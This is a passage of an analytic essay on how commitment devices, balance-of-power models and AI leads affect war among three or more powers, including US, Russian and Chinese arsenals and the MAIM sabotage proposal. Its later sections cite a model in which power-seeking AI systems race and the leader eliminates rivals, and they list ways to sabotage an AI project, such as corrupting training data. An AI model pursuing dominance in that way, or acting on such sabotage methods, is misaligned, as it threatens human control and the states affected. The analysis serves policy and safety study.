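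Private information is harder to deal with, but Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, proves a version of the folk theorem for players who know things that others don't. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose a secret only on agreed conditions, and gives examples in which these devices achieve efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure can't. In theory, then, machine commitment addresses both of Fearon's causes of war. But the theorems assume that each side can read the other's device and that the device controls what its owner does.

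### A treaty that enforces itself

Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could meet these conditions by building the device together. Assadi describes their "treaty bots" as robots designed to enforce an agreement without further instructions, which makes their makers' commitments more credible. A, B and C might jointly build an AI system that monitors missile factories and penalises any power that exceeds its quota. If it worked, the system could reliably enforce its threats, because each power could check the conditions for a penalty in advance and none could call it off.

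The penalty for breaking an agreement can be financial instead of military. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance and lose the money if they break the treaty. Assadi notes that the same method could support a peace treaty. If cheating is worth 10 and the chance of being caught is 50%, a deposit above 20 is enough to deter it. But a power that expects to win a war might accept losing its deposit, so the largest violations would still need a stronger penalty.

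For any penalty, the system has to detect the violation and identify the culprit. Let g be what a power gains by cheating and P the penalty. Let v be the chance that the system punishes it if it cheats, and w the chance that the system punishes it wrongly if it doesn't. Cheating is worth g − vP and obeying is worth −wP, so the power obeys only if

(v − w)P > g

A power that expects to be punished anyway may as well cheat. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, deterrence works only if cheating raises the chance of punishment (the gap between v and w) by more than 11 percentage points. Suppose someone disables a satellite and the system can only guess which of the three powers did it. If it picks one at random, each power has a one-in-three chance of being punished, whether or not it is guilty. The gap is then zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. B could even attack A in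 a way that implicates C.

Large violations are easier to detect than small ones. If each hidden missile has an independent 2% chance of discovery, C could probably hide one, but the chance of discovery is 64% for 50 missiles and 98% for 200. A bigger plot also needs more people, any of whom might talk. Deterrence is strong when the chance of detection grows with the size of the attack, because the violations most likely to escape notice matter least.

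The argument fails where a small violation is enough to ruin everyone. One laboratory could make a pathogen, and one buried doomsday device would do as much harm as a hundred. The argument also fails if a single method of concealment hides the whole programme, just as one new sensor could expose a whole fleet of submarines. For the argument to hold, others must also detect the cheat before it can disable the system that would punish it.

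### Checking the code

The powers must also trust that the enforcing system does what they agreed. The Underhanded C Contest is an annual competition to write a program that looks innocent to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. In 2015 its organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which aims to reduce nuclear dangers, on a scenario in which two countries agree to let inspectors scan objects that are supposed to be nuclear warheads awaiting dismantlement. Raw scans would reveal design secrets, so a computer compares each scan with a trusted reference and reports only whether they match.

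Contestants had to write code that passed every test but would later identify fakes as real warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. Assadi recounts that the winning program changed the number of bytes the comparison analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

The contest doesn't prove that joint software is hopeless, because its judges were choosing the best trick, whereas real inspectors could demand simpler code and rewrite it themselves. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, told Assadi that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. But such a proof shows only that the code matches its specification, so Heim added that one party could still exploit a misunderstanding about what the program was supposed to do.

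An enforcing AI would be much harder to check than a short C program. Assadi warns that if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their "code" may be about as hard for them to read or change as human brains are for people. If so, advanced AI systems may not be able to coordinate easily by showing each other their source code. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* also argues that full transparency is often unrealistic, and studies programs that are given only a score for how similar they are. Some cooperation is possible even then, but a similarity score is weak evidence for handing over control of a nuclear arsenal.

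Even software that works exactly as claimed depends on trustworthy sensors and hardware. C might inspect every line of the code and still lose if A had tampered with the cameras.

### False alarms and threats that collide

If no one can stop a machine from punishing a violation, no one can stop it from acting on a false alarm. On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles launched from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and told his superiors. Podvig's description of the launch procedure suggests that Soviet leaders would normally have waited for explosions on their territory before launching, so the usual account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. Still, a machine set to fire on a satellite warning would have had neither Petrov's judgment nor a rule to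 wait for explosions.

RAND lists the Dead Hand system falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. The Soviet idea of switching on an automatic mode in a crisis, and announcing it, would also have been dangerous. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that putting forces on high alert can make a crisis worse, because the other side may take it as a sign of willingness to attack.

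Rare errors become a serious problem when real violations are also rare. Suppose a power cheats once a century on average, and the enforcing system catches 90% of violations and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. More than half of its alarms will then be false. Over a century, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. A and C could tolerate that risk if the penalty were a refundable fine.

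Commitments can also conflict. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. They solve this by letting each commitment device respond to the other device's text rather than its resulting action, which ensures that every pair of devices has a definite outcome.

The outcome can be definite and still disastrous. Suppose A's machine will strike on Friday unless C's troops leave a province, and C's machine will strike on Friday unless A has switched its machine off. The two threats don't contradict each other, but if neither demand is met, both machines will strike on Friday.

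### Races to commit

Two powers might end up like this because each wanted to commit first. If A has visibly bound itself to fight for the province, C can only give in or suffer a war, so C wants to bind itself before A does. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the "commitment races" problem in 2019. Powers gain an advantage by committing before they have thought carefully or learned much about their rivals, which is when they are most likely to commit to something stupid.

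Say that the province is worth 10 to each power, that sharing it gives each 5, and that war costs each 90. If only one power races to commit, it gets the full 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, there is a chance m that each binds itself before noticing that the other has, and they go to war. Otherwise each is equally likely to win. A power in a race can expect

5(1 − m) − 90m

If both powers race, each gets 3.1 when m = 2%. Racing is then the best choice whatever the other side does, so both race, although sharing would have given them 5 each. When m = 10%, each gets −4.5 if both race, so a power that expects its rival to race does better to give in. Giving in becomes the better response at about m = 5%. Better communications that make collisions rarer could therefore tempt both powers to race, and a 2% chance of nuclear war in every dispute is far too high for a world that has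 to last.

### The same device, used for extortion

"If you invade, I will retaliate" and "if you don't pay me, I will attack" have the same structure, and a device that can enforce one can enforce the other. Tennenholtz's theorem applies equally to both. In the weapons game, A could write a program and demand that C submit an identical one. The program makes A build 40% of the time and hold back otherwise, makes C always hold back, and makes each side build if the other's program is different. C accepts because it gets 60% of 3, or 1.8, by accepting and at most 1 by refusing. A gets 3.8 and would get at most 1 if it changed its own program, so this is an equilibrium in the same sense as the fair one.

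The powers may disagree about what the present situation is, and so about whether a threat protects it (deterrence) or tries to change it (extortion). If A seized the province last year, C's demand for its return looks like extortion to A and like defence to C. A treaty could fix a baseline, such as the borders on a certain date, and that would probably do more to prevent extortion than making the machines cleverer.

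C can also commit to refusing unfair offers. If A knows this before it writes its program, it has no reason to make one. But if A has already bound itself, both get 1, and the two powers are back in a race. A milder rule costs less when they honestly disagree about what is fair. C could accept A's offer with a probability of 70% and refuse it otherwise. A then expects

0.7 × 3.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.96

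which is slightly less than the 3 it would get from the fair deal, so the demand doesn't pay. C still gets about 1.6 on average, compared with 1 if it always refused. With nuclear weapons, though, a 30% chance of refusal could mean a 30% chance of war.

### Conditional commitments and surrogate goals

One remedy for collisions is to let a commitment take effect only if it is compatible with the others. In the shop example, Kalai and colleagues have the newspaper check that any two advertisements produce definite prices before it prints them. A, B and C could set up a joint registry that does the same for threats and also rejects any pair that would lead both sides to strike. If commitments took effect only after the others had time to read them, most of the advantage of being first would disappear. However, the registry would cover only the threats that states submit to it. Perimeter was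 in service for about eight years before it was first described publicly, and a power that wanted to commit first could build its device in secret and reveal it when it was ready.

Surrogate goals are meant to reduce the harm from threats that can't be prevented. The researcher Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2018 for advanced AI systems. An AI system's designers would give it an extra goal of preventing something harmless, so that anyone who wanted to threaten the system would target that goal instead of its real ones. Suppose C has trained the AI system that negotiates for it to treat the destruction of a certain empty satellite as equal to the loss of a city. A can now extort C by threatening the satellite. A gets the same concessions as it would by threatening a city, but if talks break down and A carries out the threat, C loses a satellite and nobody dies.

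A surrogate goal works only if C gives in to threats against the satellite exactly as often as it would to threats against the city. If it gives in less often, A will go back to threatening the city. If it gives in more often, it becomes easier to exploit. A must also find the satellite about as easy to threaten as the city, and must believe that C's system really has the goal of protecting it. To confirm this, A would have to inspect the system, which raises all the difficulties of the disarmament code. Even a surrogate goal that works perfectly doesn't stop extortion, because A still gets its concessions.

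Surrogate goals could also weaken deterrence. If A's AI system had a satellite of its own to protect, C could in principle deter A by threatening to shoot the satellite down. But A's human leaders would know that they stood to lose only a satellite, and might overrule their AI system and attack. C would therefore be wise to keep some of its missiles aimed at A's cities.

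## Testing the balance with three or more powers

The reasoning about submarines, shields and threats has mostly involved one attacker and one defender, and a balance that holds between two powers may not hold among three. If the powers are A, B and C, for example, C can't aim the same missile at both A's cities and B's.

### Whether more powers make war less likely

In 1964 Deutsch and Singer argued that more powers bring more stability, mainly because attention is limited and a state can't get deep into a conflict without giving its opponent a good deal of it. If a power divides its attention equally, a single rival gets all of it, each of two rivals gets half, and each of eight gets 12.5%. More powers should also create more overlapping interests, so that two states that dispute a border may still be partners in trade. Finally, having more powers should slow arms races, because each state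 will see only some of a rival's new weapons as meant for it.

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the opposite case the same year. With only two great powers, each knows who its opponent is, watches it constantly and can answer a threat by building up its own forces instead of relying on allies. Waltz thought that watching each other so closely made them careful. With several powers, each can misjudge who will fight on whose side. In 1914 alliances pulled one great power after another into a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would stop Germany.

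Systems of three great powers may be unusually unstable. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that each pair in a three-power world is as tense as the single pair in a two-power world, and that a power facing the other two has no potential ally left. The evidence comes from three ancient systems: Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and three Chinese states in the sixth. Over a combined 174 years, these powers fought nine "central wars", meaning intense wars that involved most of the great powers and could threaten a great power's survival. That is one every 19 years. Motin's earlier work found one every 39 years in multipolar systems and one every 35 in two-power systems.

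Nine wars is a small sample. If three-power systems had one central war every 39 years on average, nine or more in 174 years would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Motin accepts that the Three Kingdoms period could count as one long conflict, which would leave seven wars and raise that probability to 16%. Also, none of these states had anything like nuclear weapons.

How the three systems ended matters more for durable stability. They lasted 58 years on average. In one, Egypt fell into civil war and its two rivals secretly agreed to divide its territories. In the others, Wei conquered Shu and Northern Zhou conquered Northern Qi. These endings fit Deutsch and Singer's view that even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, though more slowly than two-power ones. They hoped only that a world with more powers would give people time to find a more dependable basis for order.

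The second-strongest power started seven of Motin's nine wars and the weakest started none. Motin argues that the weakest power gains nothing from destroying one rival, because it would then be alone with a much stronger one.

### Buying off an attacker

The fear of being next is central to the model in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986). States in the model want more resources but put their own survival first. Total resources are fixed. A coalition with more than half of them can take everything from the rest, and a state with exactly half can hold out against everyone else.

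In the three-power world, A has 120 units, B has 100 and C has 80, so any two can defeat the third. A and B might attack C and divide its 80 units, but B would refuse to join if A were to take more than 30. If A ended up with 151, for example, B would have 149 and A could conquer it. Both are safe only if each ends up with 150 units, half of the total.

C can give A the same result without a war by handing over 30 units, which leaves A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50. A then has nothing to gain from joining B in an attack, because one more unit would give A more than half the total, and B would be helping A become strong enough to conquer it. B could still attack C alone, but A could stop it and would have a reason to, since B would be as strong as A if it won.

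A threatened power will pay whichever attacker is cheaper to raise to 150.

| Threatened power | Cheapest payment | Resources afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A, by B and C | 50 to B | 70, 150, 80 |
| B, by A and C | 30 to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| C, by A and B | 30 to A | 150, 100, 50 |

All three powers survive in every case, though the strongest has to give up the most. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call this survival system stability, meaning that no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter, because it allows the distribution of resources to change only through unequal growth. The three powers start with only system stability and gain resource stability as well once one of them holds exactly half the resources.

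On these assumptions, three powers are safer than two. Without C, if A had 160 units and B had 140, A would conquer B because B would have nobody to buy off. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) also finds that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number, although systems of two to five powers can be stable.

C survives because another power might need it as an ally, but a smaller power may not have that protection. Suppose four powers have 100, 100, 90 and 10 units. Any two of the large powers have a majority without the small one, and no large power can reach a majority with only the small one's help. The small power also cannot raise any other power to 150 units, half the total, so nothing in the model protects it.

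Niou and Ordeshook (1990) later showed in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* that a balance of power can protect every state even if nobody can enforce an agreement. They concluded only that at least one such world exists, and compared it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

### Costly wars and broken promises

In the basic model, war destroys nothing. If conquering C would destroy half of its resources, A and B would have only 40 units to share. The total would fall to 260 and the safe limit to 130 each, so A would gain 10 instead of 30, and C could buy it off for slightly more than 10. If the fighting also destroyed 20 units each of A's and B's resources, the safe limit would fall to 110. A would end up with less than the 120 it started with, so it wouldn't attack even if C offered nothing.

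Destruction therefore makes C safer from a joint attack, but it can also produce a dominant power by accident. If A and B fight each other and each loses 80 units, they are left with 40 and 20. C stayed out and still has 80, more than half of the remaining 140, so it can defeat A and B together. This happens whenever A and B each lose more than 70 units.

The settlement at exactly half is fragile as well. After C's transfer, A has 150 units and the others have 150 between them. A would gain a majority if B lost one unit to a bad harvest, or if A grew slightly faster than the others.

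Transferring thirty units of land, people and factories to C also takes time. Wagner notes that buying off an attacker works only if the other attacker can't respond before the transfer is complete. If B sees the transfer coming, it can make C a counter-offer, and B and C may both do better by joining forces against A.

Once C has transferred resources to A, its safety doesn't depend on A keeping a promise, because A's own interest keeps it from joining another attack. Promises between attackers matter more. If A and B invade C, A may seize more than its share and turn on B. Wagner argues that attackers' inability to stop an ally from taking too much helps victims stay independent, and that the whole system might become less stable if states got better at making binding agreements. This is a problem for the self-enforcing treaties and mutually inspecting programs meant to keep the peace,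 because they could also let A and B guarantee each other an even split of C.

A moderate advantage for defence could hurt C in the same way. Suppose an attacker needs twice the defender's resources to win. A and B together can still conquer C, but neither could then conquer the other without holding 200 of the 300 units, so B can help divide C without much fear of being next. C could therefore be worse off with a moderate defensive advantage than with none, though a large one, such as three to one, would protect it completely.

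### What retaliation changes

If C could destroy the cities of both A and B even after they attacked it together, its safety would no longer depend on its value as an ally. Its resources would matter less than the number of its weapons that survived the attack. But threatening punishment also has problems when there are more than two powers.

One difficulty with three or more powers is working out who to punish for an attack. In a two-power world, a state can usually assume that a major attack came from its only rival. With three powers it has two suspects, and with nine it has eight. Satellites can often show where a land-based missile came from, but it may be much harder to identify who launched a missile from a submarine, disabled a satellite or released a pathogen.

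With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 90, an attacker is deterred if the chance of retaliation is above 10%. Suppose A would retaliate 15% of the time, but would blame the right power only 60% of the time. The attacker then faces a 9% chance of punishment, so the attack has a positive expected value. The attacker gains even more if A hits the wrong power and ruins a second rival. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party provokes between two others.

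A could threaten to retaliate against every suspect. B would then have a strong reason to stop C from attacking, but also a reason to strike A first if B expected to be falsely accused. A would be safer with forces that can survive for weeks, because it could investigate before firing.

A bystander can also gain from a war it did not cause. If A and B destroy each other's cities, C may be the strongest power left. That should make A and B more careful, but it also gives each a reason to keep weapons in reserve for C, or to attack C as well so that C can't take over afterwards. The American nuclear war plan of the early 1960s included strikes on China as well as the Soviet Union, even if China had not joined the war.

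Facing two opponents also changes how many weapons a power wants. If A wants 50 warheads to survive for each rival and expects a quarter of its force to survive a first strike, it needs 200 warheads against one rival and 400 against two. All three powers can meet that standard at once. They can't all have as many warheads as their two rivals combined. Call the three arsenals x, y and z. The first two powers would need

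x ≥ y + z and y ≥ x + z

and adding these together gives z ≤ 0. An arms race in which each power insists on matching the other two has no stopping point, whereas one in which each wants only to be able to retaliate does.

### Counting the pairs

Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three powers and 36 for nine, the present number of nuclear-armed states. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war would be 0.3% with three powers and 3.5% with nine. The 3.5% figure is too high for the real world, because many of the 36 pairs, such as Britain and France, are not rivals.

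The risks are not independent either, because a programme aimed at one small country can affect several pairs of countries that have no direct quarrel with it. Chyba and Legvold (2020), in *Strategic Stability & Nuclear War*, describe how American defences against a few North Korean missiles look to China and Russia like the start of a shield against Chinese and Russian missiles. China's response may then affect what India decides to build, which in turn matters to Pakistan.

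A war between two powers can draw in a third. Suppose each pair among A, B and C has a 1% chance of starting a war each year. If wars never spread, the chance of all three being at war in the same year is about 0.03%. If the third power joins half of the wars, that chance rises to about 1.5%, roughly fifty times as high. A's own chance of being in a war rises only from about 2% to 2.5%, so a government that looks only at its own risk may miss most of the change.

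Links can also lower a pair's risk. Fear of A may keep B and C on good terms, as Motin found with the two weaker powers in most of the ancient cases. But the peace between B and C then depends on A and could weaken if A declined.

### The United States, Russia and China

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, some 130 more than a year earlier, and the rest were mostly retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

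| Country | Estimated warheads in military stockpile |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 (2026) |
| United States | 3,700 (February 2026) |
| China | Low 600s (through 2024) |

The Russian figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists, and the American one from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. China's is a Pentagon estimate quoted by Schneider (2026) in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. The Pentagon also reported that China had slowed its production of warheads, but Schneider distrusts the Pentagon's record. The general commanding American nuclear forces said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* cites a projection of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030.

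Counting the warheads that would survive a first strike and reach each opponent is a better test of the balance than comparing total stockpiles. A first strike that destroyed 90% of China's 600 warheads would leave 60, which could still ruin either rival if they got through. Putting the totals straight into Niou and Ordeshook's model would miss this. With China at 600, the three stockpiles add up to 8,700 and Russia has slightly more than half, which would mean that it could defeat the United States and China together. That is implausible, because warheads don't cancel each other out as armies might.

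American planning has moved towards facing Russia and China at once. The Diplomat's *Nuclear Stability in the 21st Century* describes guidance issued in 2024 under which the United States should be able to deter both simultaneously, and to prevail if deterrence fails. The United States may need few or no extra weapons to deter both, but it would need about 1,300 more warheads than it has now to match both, which would give Russia a reason to build more too. Russia and China also have some interest in each other's strength. In Breaking Defense (2025), the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen says that part of Russia likes China's build-up because it helps Russia against the United States.

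A third power can also undermine a treaty between two. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 barred Washington and Moscow from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but China was free to build them. The United States left the treaty in 2019, officially because Russia was cheating. Chyba and Legvold report that the political scientist Steven Miller argues China's missiles were part of the real reason.

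New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Before it expired in February 2026, Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to its main limits for another year. Donald Trump first said this sounded like a good idea but later turned it down, and his administration called for talks that included China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that China has never joined an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms. The administration also wants a new treaty to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START left out. The Federation of American Scientists puts their number at 1,794.

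The Shenzhen summit had not led to negotiations on limits by early December. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promised dialogue useful but badly insufficient, since the five oldest nuclear powers have held a similar one since 2010 without tangible arms control results. One hint of movement was that Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

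Trump's account of China's position shows why a deal between any two of the United States, Russia and China is hard. According to the Arms Control Association, he told Fox News that China would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. That would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its stockpile and Russia with 4,400, so the United States could hardly accept without a large Russian cut as well. Russia has asked for Britain and France to join any multilateral talks, which would increase the number of pairs of countries from three to ten.

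Agreements that don't limit weapons avoid most of this arithmetic. The United States and Russia already warn each other before certain missile launches, and so do Russia and China. The United States and China have no such agreement, but the European Council on Foreign Relations notes that China voluntarily told Washington about missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The Council considers a three-way agreement one of the more feasible short-term steps, and suggests that China could also set up a round-the-clock crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow. On 11 September 2001, American officials used the Washington centre to assure the Kremlin that the American alert was not aimed at Russia.

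## Detecting and deterring a bid for dominance

Crisis centres and launch notices can help evenly matched powers avoid accidents, but they don't stop one power from outgrowing the rest. A starts with 120 units and B and C hold 180 together, so A has to grow by half relative to them to match their combined total. That takes about 41 years if A outgrows them by 1% a year, a little over eight years at 5%, and about a year and a half at 30%. This can happen without anyone inventing a weapon or breaking a treaty. A may not intend a bid for dominance, but B and C can't be sure of that, and they may have to choose between striking early and submitting later.

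### Why a declining power might strike

In his 2006 work on commitment problems, Robert Powell identified large, rapid shifts in power as the common mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that bring future bargaining power. A rising state can't bind itself to stay generous, so its rivals have to rely on the concessions it makes now. Those concessions can make up for what the rivals will lose later if power shifts slowly, but not if it shifts fast enough.

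Suppose that each unit of resources yields 1 unit of income a year, so the world earns 300 a year, and that leaders look ten years ahead. B and C together have a 60% chance of defeating A today. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the world's income and give the winner the rest. For B and C, fighting now is worth

0.6 × 240 × 10 = 1,440

If they wait a year, the most A can give them in the meantime is the whole world's income for that year, 300. After that, A has no reason to concede more than they could win by fighting. If q is their chance of victory next year, waiting is worth at most

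300 + q × 240 × 9

This exceeds 1,440 only if q is above about 53%. A can therefore prevent war if its growth will cut B and C's chance of victory from 60% to 57%. If an AI project is about to cut that chance to 20%, A's best believable offer is worth 732, and B and C do better to fight. War would leave A with only 960 on average, so A would willingly promise them 1,500 of the ten-year total of 3,000, but they have no reason to believe that A would keep the promise.

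B and C also have to act together. Each would prefer the other to do most of the fighting, and A can try to persuade one of them to stay out by offering concessions.

Governments don't always follow this calculation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Leaders may tolerate a larger shift than the model allows because they doubt their own forecasts or are unwilling to start a war.

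Secure nuclear forces also weaken the case for preventive war, because they give C less to fear from A's growth and far more to lose by attacking. The danger then comes from anything that might let A escape retaliation.

### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simple model of a race for dominance in *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether several power-seeking AI systems could coexist or the first would eliminate the rest. The model also applies to states that rely on such systems.

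The attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The defence time is how long the follower needs to prepare a defence that would stop it. The lag is how far the follower is behind. Both sides must first develop a system capable of starting this work, but the model assumes that this takes them equally long, so it cancels out. The leader wins if

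attack time < lag + defence time

The table uses two sets of figures from *The Polarity Problem*, treated here as days from the moment A can begin preparing its attack.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | A can attack on | C's defence is ready on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 6 | Day 63 | A wins |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 30 | Day 18 | C is ready in time |

With a 60-day lag, even an instant defence wouldn't save C, because A attacks 54 days before C can start work. With a 15-day lag, C has 12 days to spare.

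Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat these figures as averages with some uncertainty around them. A is then almost certain to win the race with the 60-day lag and has about a 0.3% chance of winning the other. But the 0.3% figure is based on a standard deviation of only three days for both the lag and the attack time, and no intelligence agency could hope to estimate them that precisely. If both standard deviations are ten days, A's chance of winning rises to about 20%.

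A might still decide not to attack. If A would gain 10 from success and lose 90 from failure, it has to be more than 90% confident of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If it would lose only 10, more than 50% is enough, and if it would lose nothing, any chance of success is enough. *The Polarity Problem* concludes that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

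Secrecy can make A more cautious, because a power that doesn't know whether it is ahead has good reason to work on defence first. Having more rivals can also make A more cautious, since it has to defeat them all. If A has an independent 90% chance of beating each rival, it has an 81% chance of beating two but only a 43% chance of beating eight. The chances may not be independent, though, because a method that disables B's computers might work just as well on C's.

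A nuclear-armed C may not need time to prepare a defence, because its submarines are already at sea. C's security then depends on whether A could use its lead to develop an attack that those submarines would neither deter nor survive.

### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

Hendrycks and his co-authors think it could, and describe two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon to wreck a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation and decide its rivals' fate.

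The route they worry about most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of a system that worked 100 times as fast as a human researcher, the copies would do the work of a million researchers, though progress would also depend on chips and experiments. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

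*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, applies similar arithmetic to submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, navies would face a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. The paper treats a decisive advantage as an open question, and none of the experts interviewed for it felt confident predicting the outcome.

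James Fearon is much more sceptical, arguing that even a superintelligent system is unlikely to help a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that a disarming strike would be difficult, and that a state with a brilliant weapon design would still have to manufacture the weapon, train people to use it and rely on thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

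Fearon also argues that nuclear weapons have turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, which go to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. C can keep raising that risk after its army has lost, and its leaders probably care more about keeping their country than A's leaders care about taking it. Fearon does expect an AI lead to matter against states without nuclear weapons, and sometimes in disputes over marginal territory.

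His argument is convincing as long as C can respond to each new threat before A exploits it. It is weaker if A's technology advances ten times as fast as C's, because decoys, new submarines and better-protected command networks all take time to build, and C would still build them at its old pace.

Some direct evidence on the pace of AI development now comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which examined the AI company Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026),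 METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, though with a lot of uncertainty, and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months.

METR also cautioned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

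A doubling of pace can affect a race between states in two ways. Suppose C is six months behind A when A's pace doubles. If C's pace also doubles six months later, the lag stays at six months, but each month of it represents twice as much progress as before. If only A speeds up, then after a year C is 18 months behind, measured at C's own pace. METR studied one company, so its figures can't show which of these is happening between countries.

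### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that rivals could sabotage the leader's AI project instead of going to war or submitting. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang wrote the paper. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

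A's rivals threaten to attack its AI project's data, software, chips and electricity, rather than cities, if A bids for dominance through AI. They have reason to act if they think A could use its AI to dominate them or could lose control of it, because either might threaten their survival. Any rival can act alone, so C doesn't have to persuade B to join a war.

The attacks form an escalation ladder:

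1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete its code.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

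Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that A could protect its project by building it underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

MAIM mostly works by denial, although its name imitates MAD. C's threat to sabotage A's project is much easier to believe than a threat to destroy A's cities, because successful sabotage would make C safer, while destroying the cities would gain C nothing.

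On the other hand, A loses much less if it tries and fails. Say that dominance is worth 90 to A and a ruined project costs it 10. By the inequality used earlier for nuclear retaliation, A's rivals have to stop the project with a probability above

90 / (90 + 10) = 90%

In the nuclear example, where the attacker stood to gain 10 and lose 90, a 10% chance of retaliation was enough to deter it. A can also try again. If its rivals have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, A has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

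MAIM's inventors write that the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades", and they hope that states will accept inspections to benefit from more capable AI. If they are right, MAIM could at best give A, B and C time to arrange something more durable.

### Whether rivals would see it coming

Deterrence by sabotage fails if C doesn't know that A is making a bid. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that signals visible from outside probably can't alone show whether computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the photograph won't show whether the computers inside are being used to design medicines or to train a system to do AI research.

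Company publications may not help much either. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic then removed much of METR's evidence from the November assessment. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that publishing the evidence might have helped others go faster. He says outsiders find the pace hard to judge because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

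Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying is easy. To spy on most companies, they say, a state would need only a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. But they also want developers to protect their models from thieves and terrorists, and that security would make C's spying harder too. Inspections are a better answer, if A will allow them. States can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and an AI inspector might one day examine a project and report only whether it complied.

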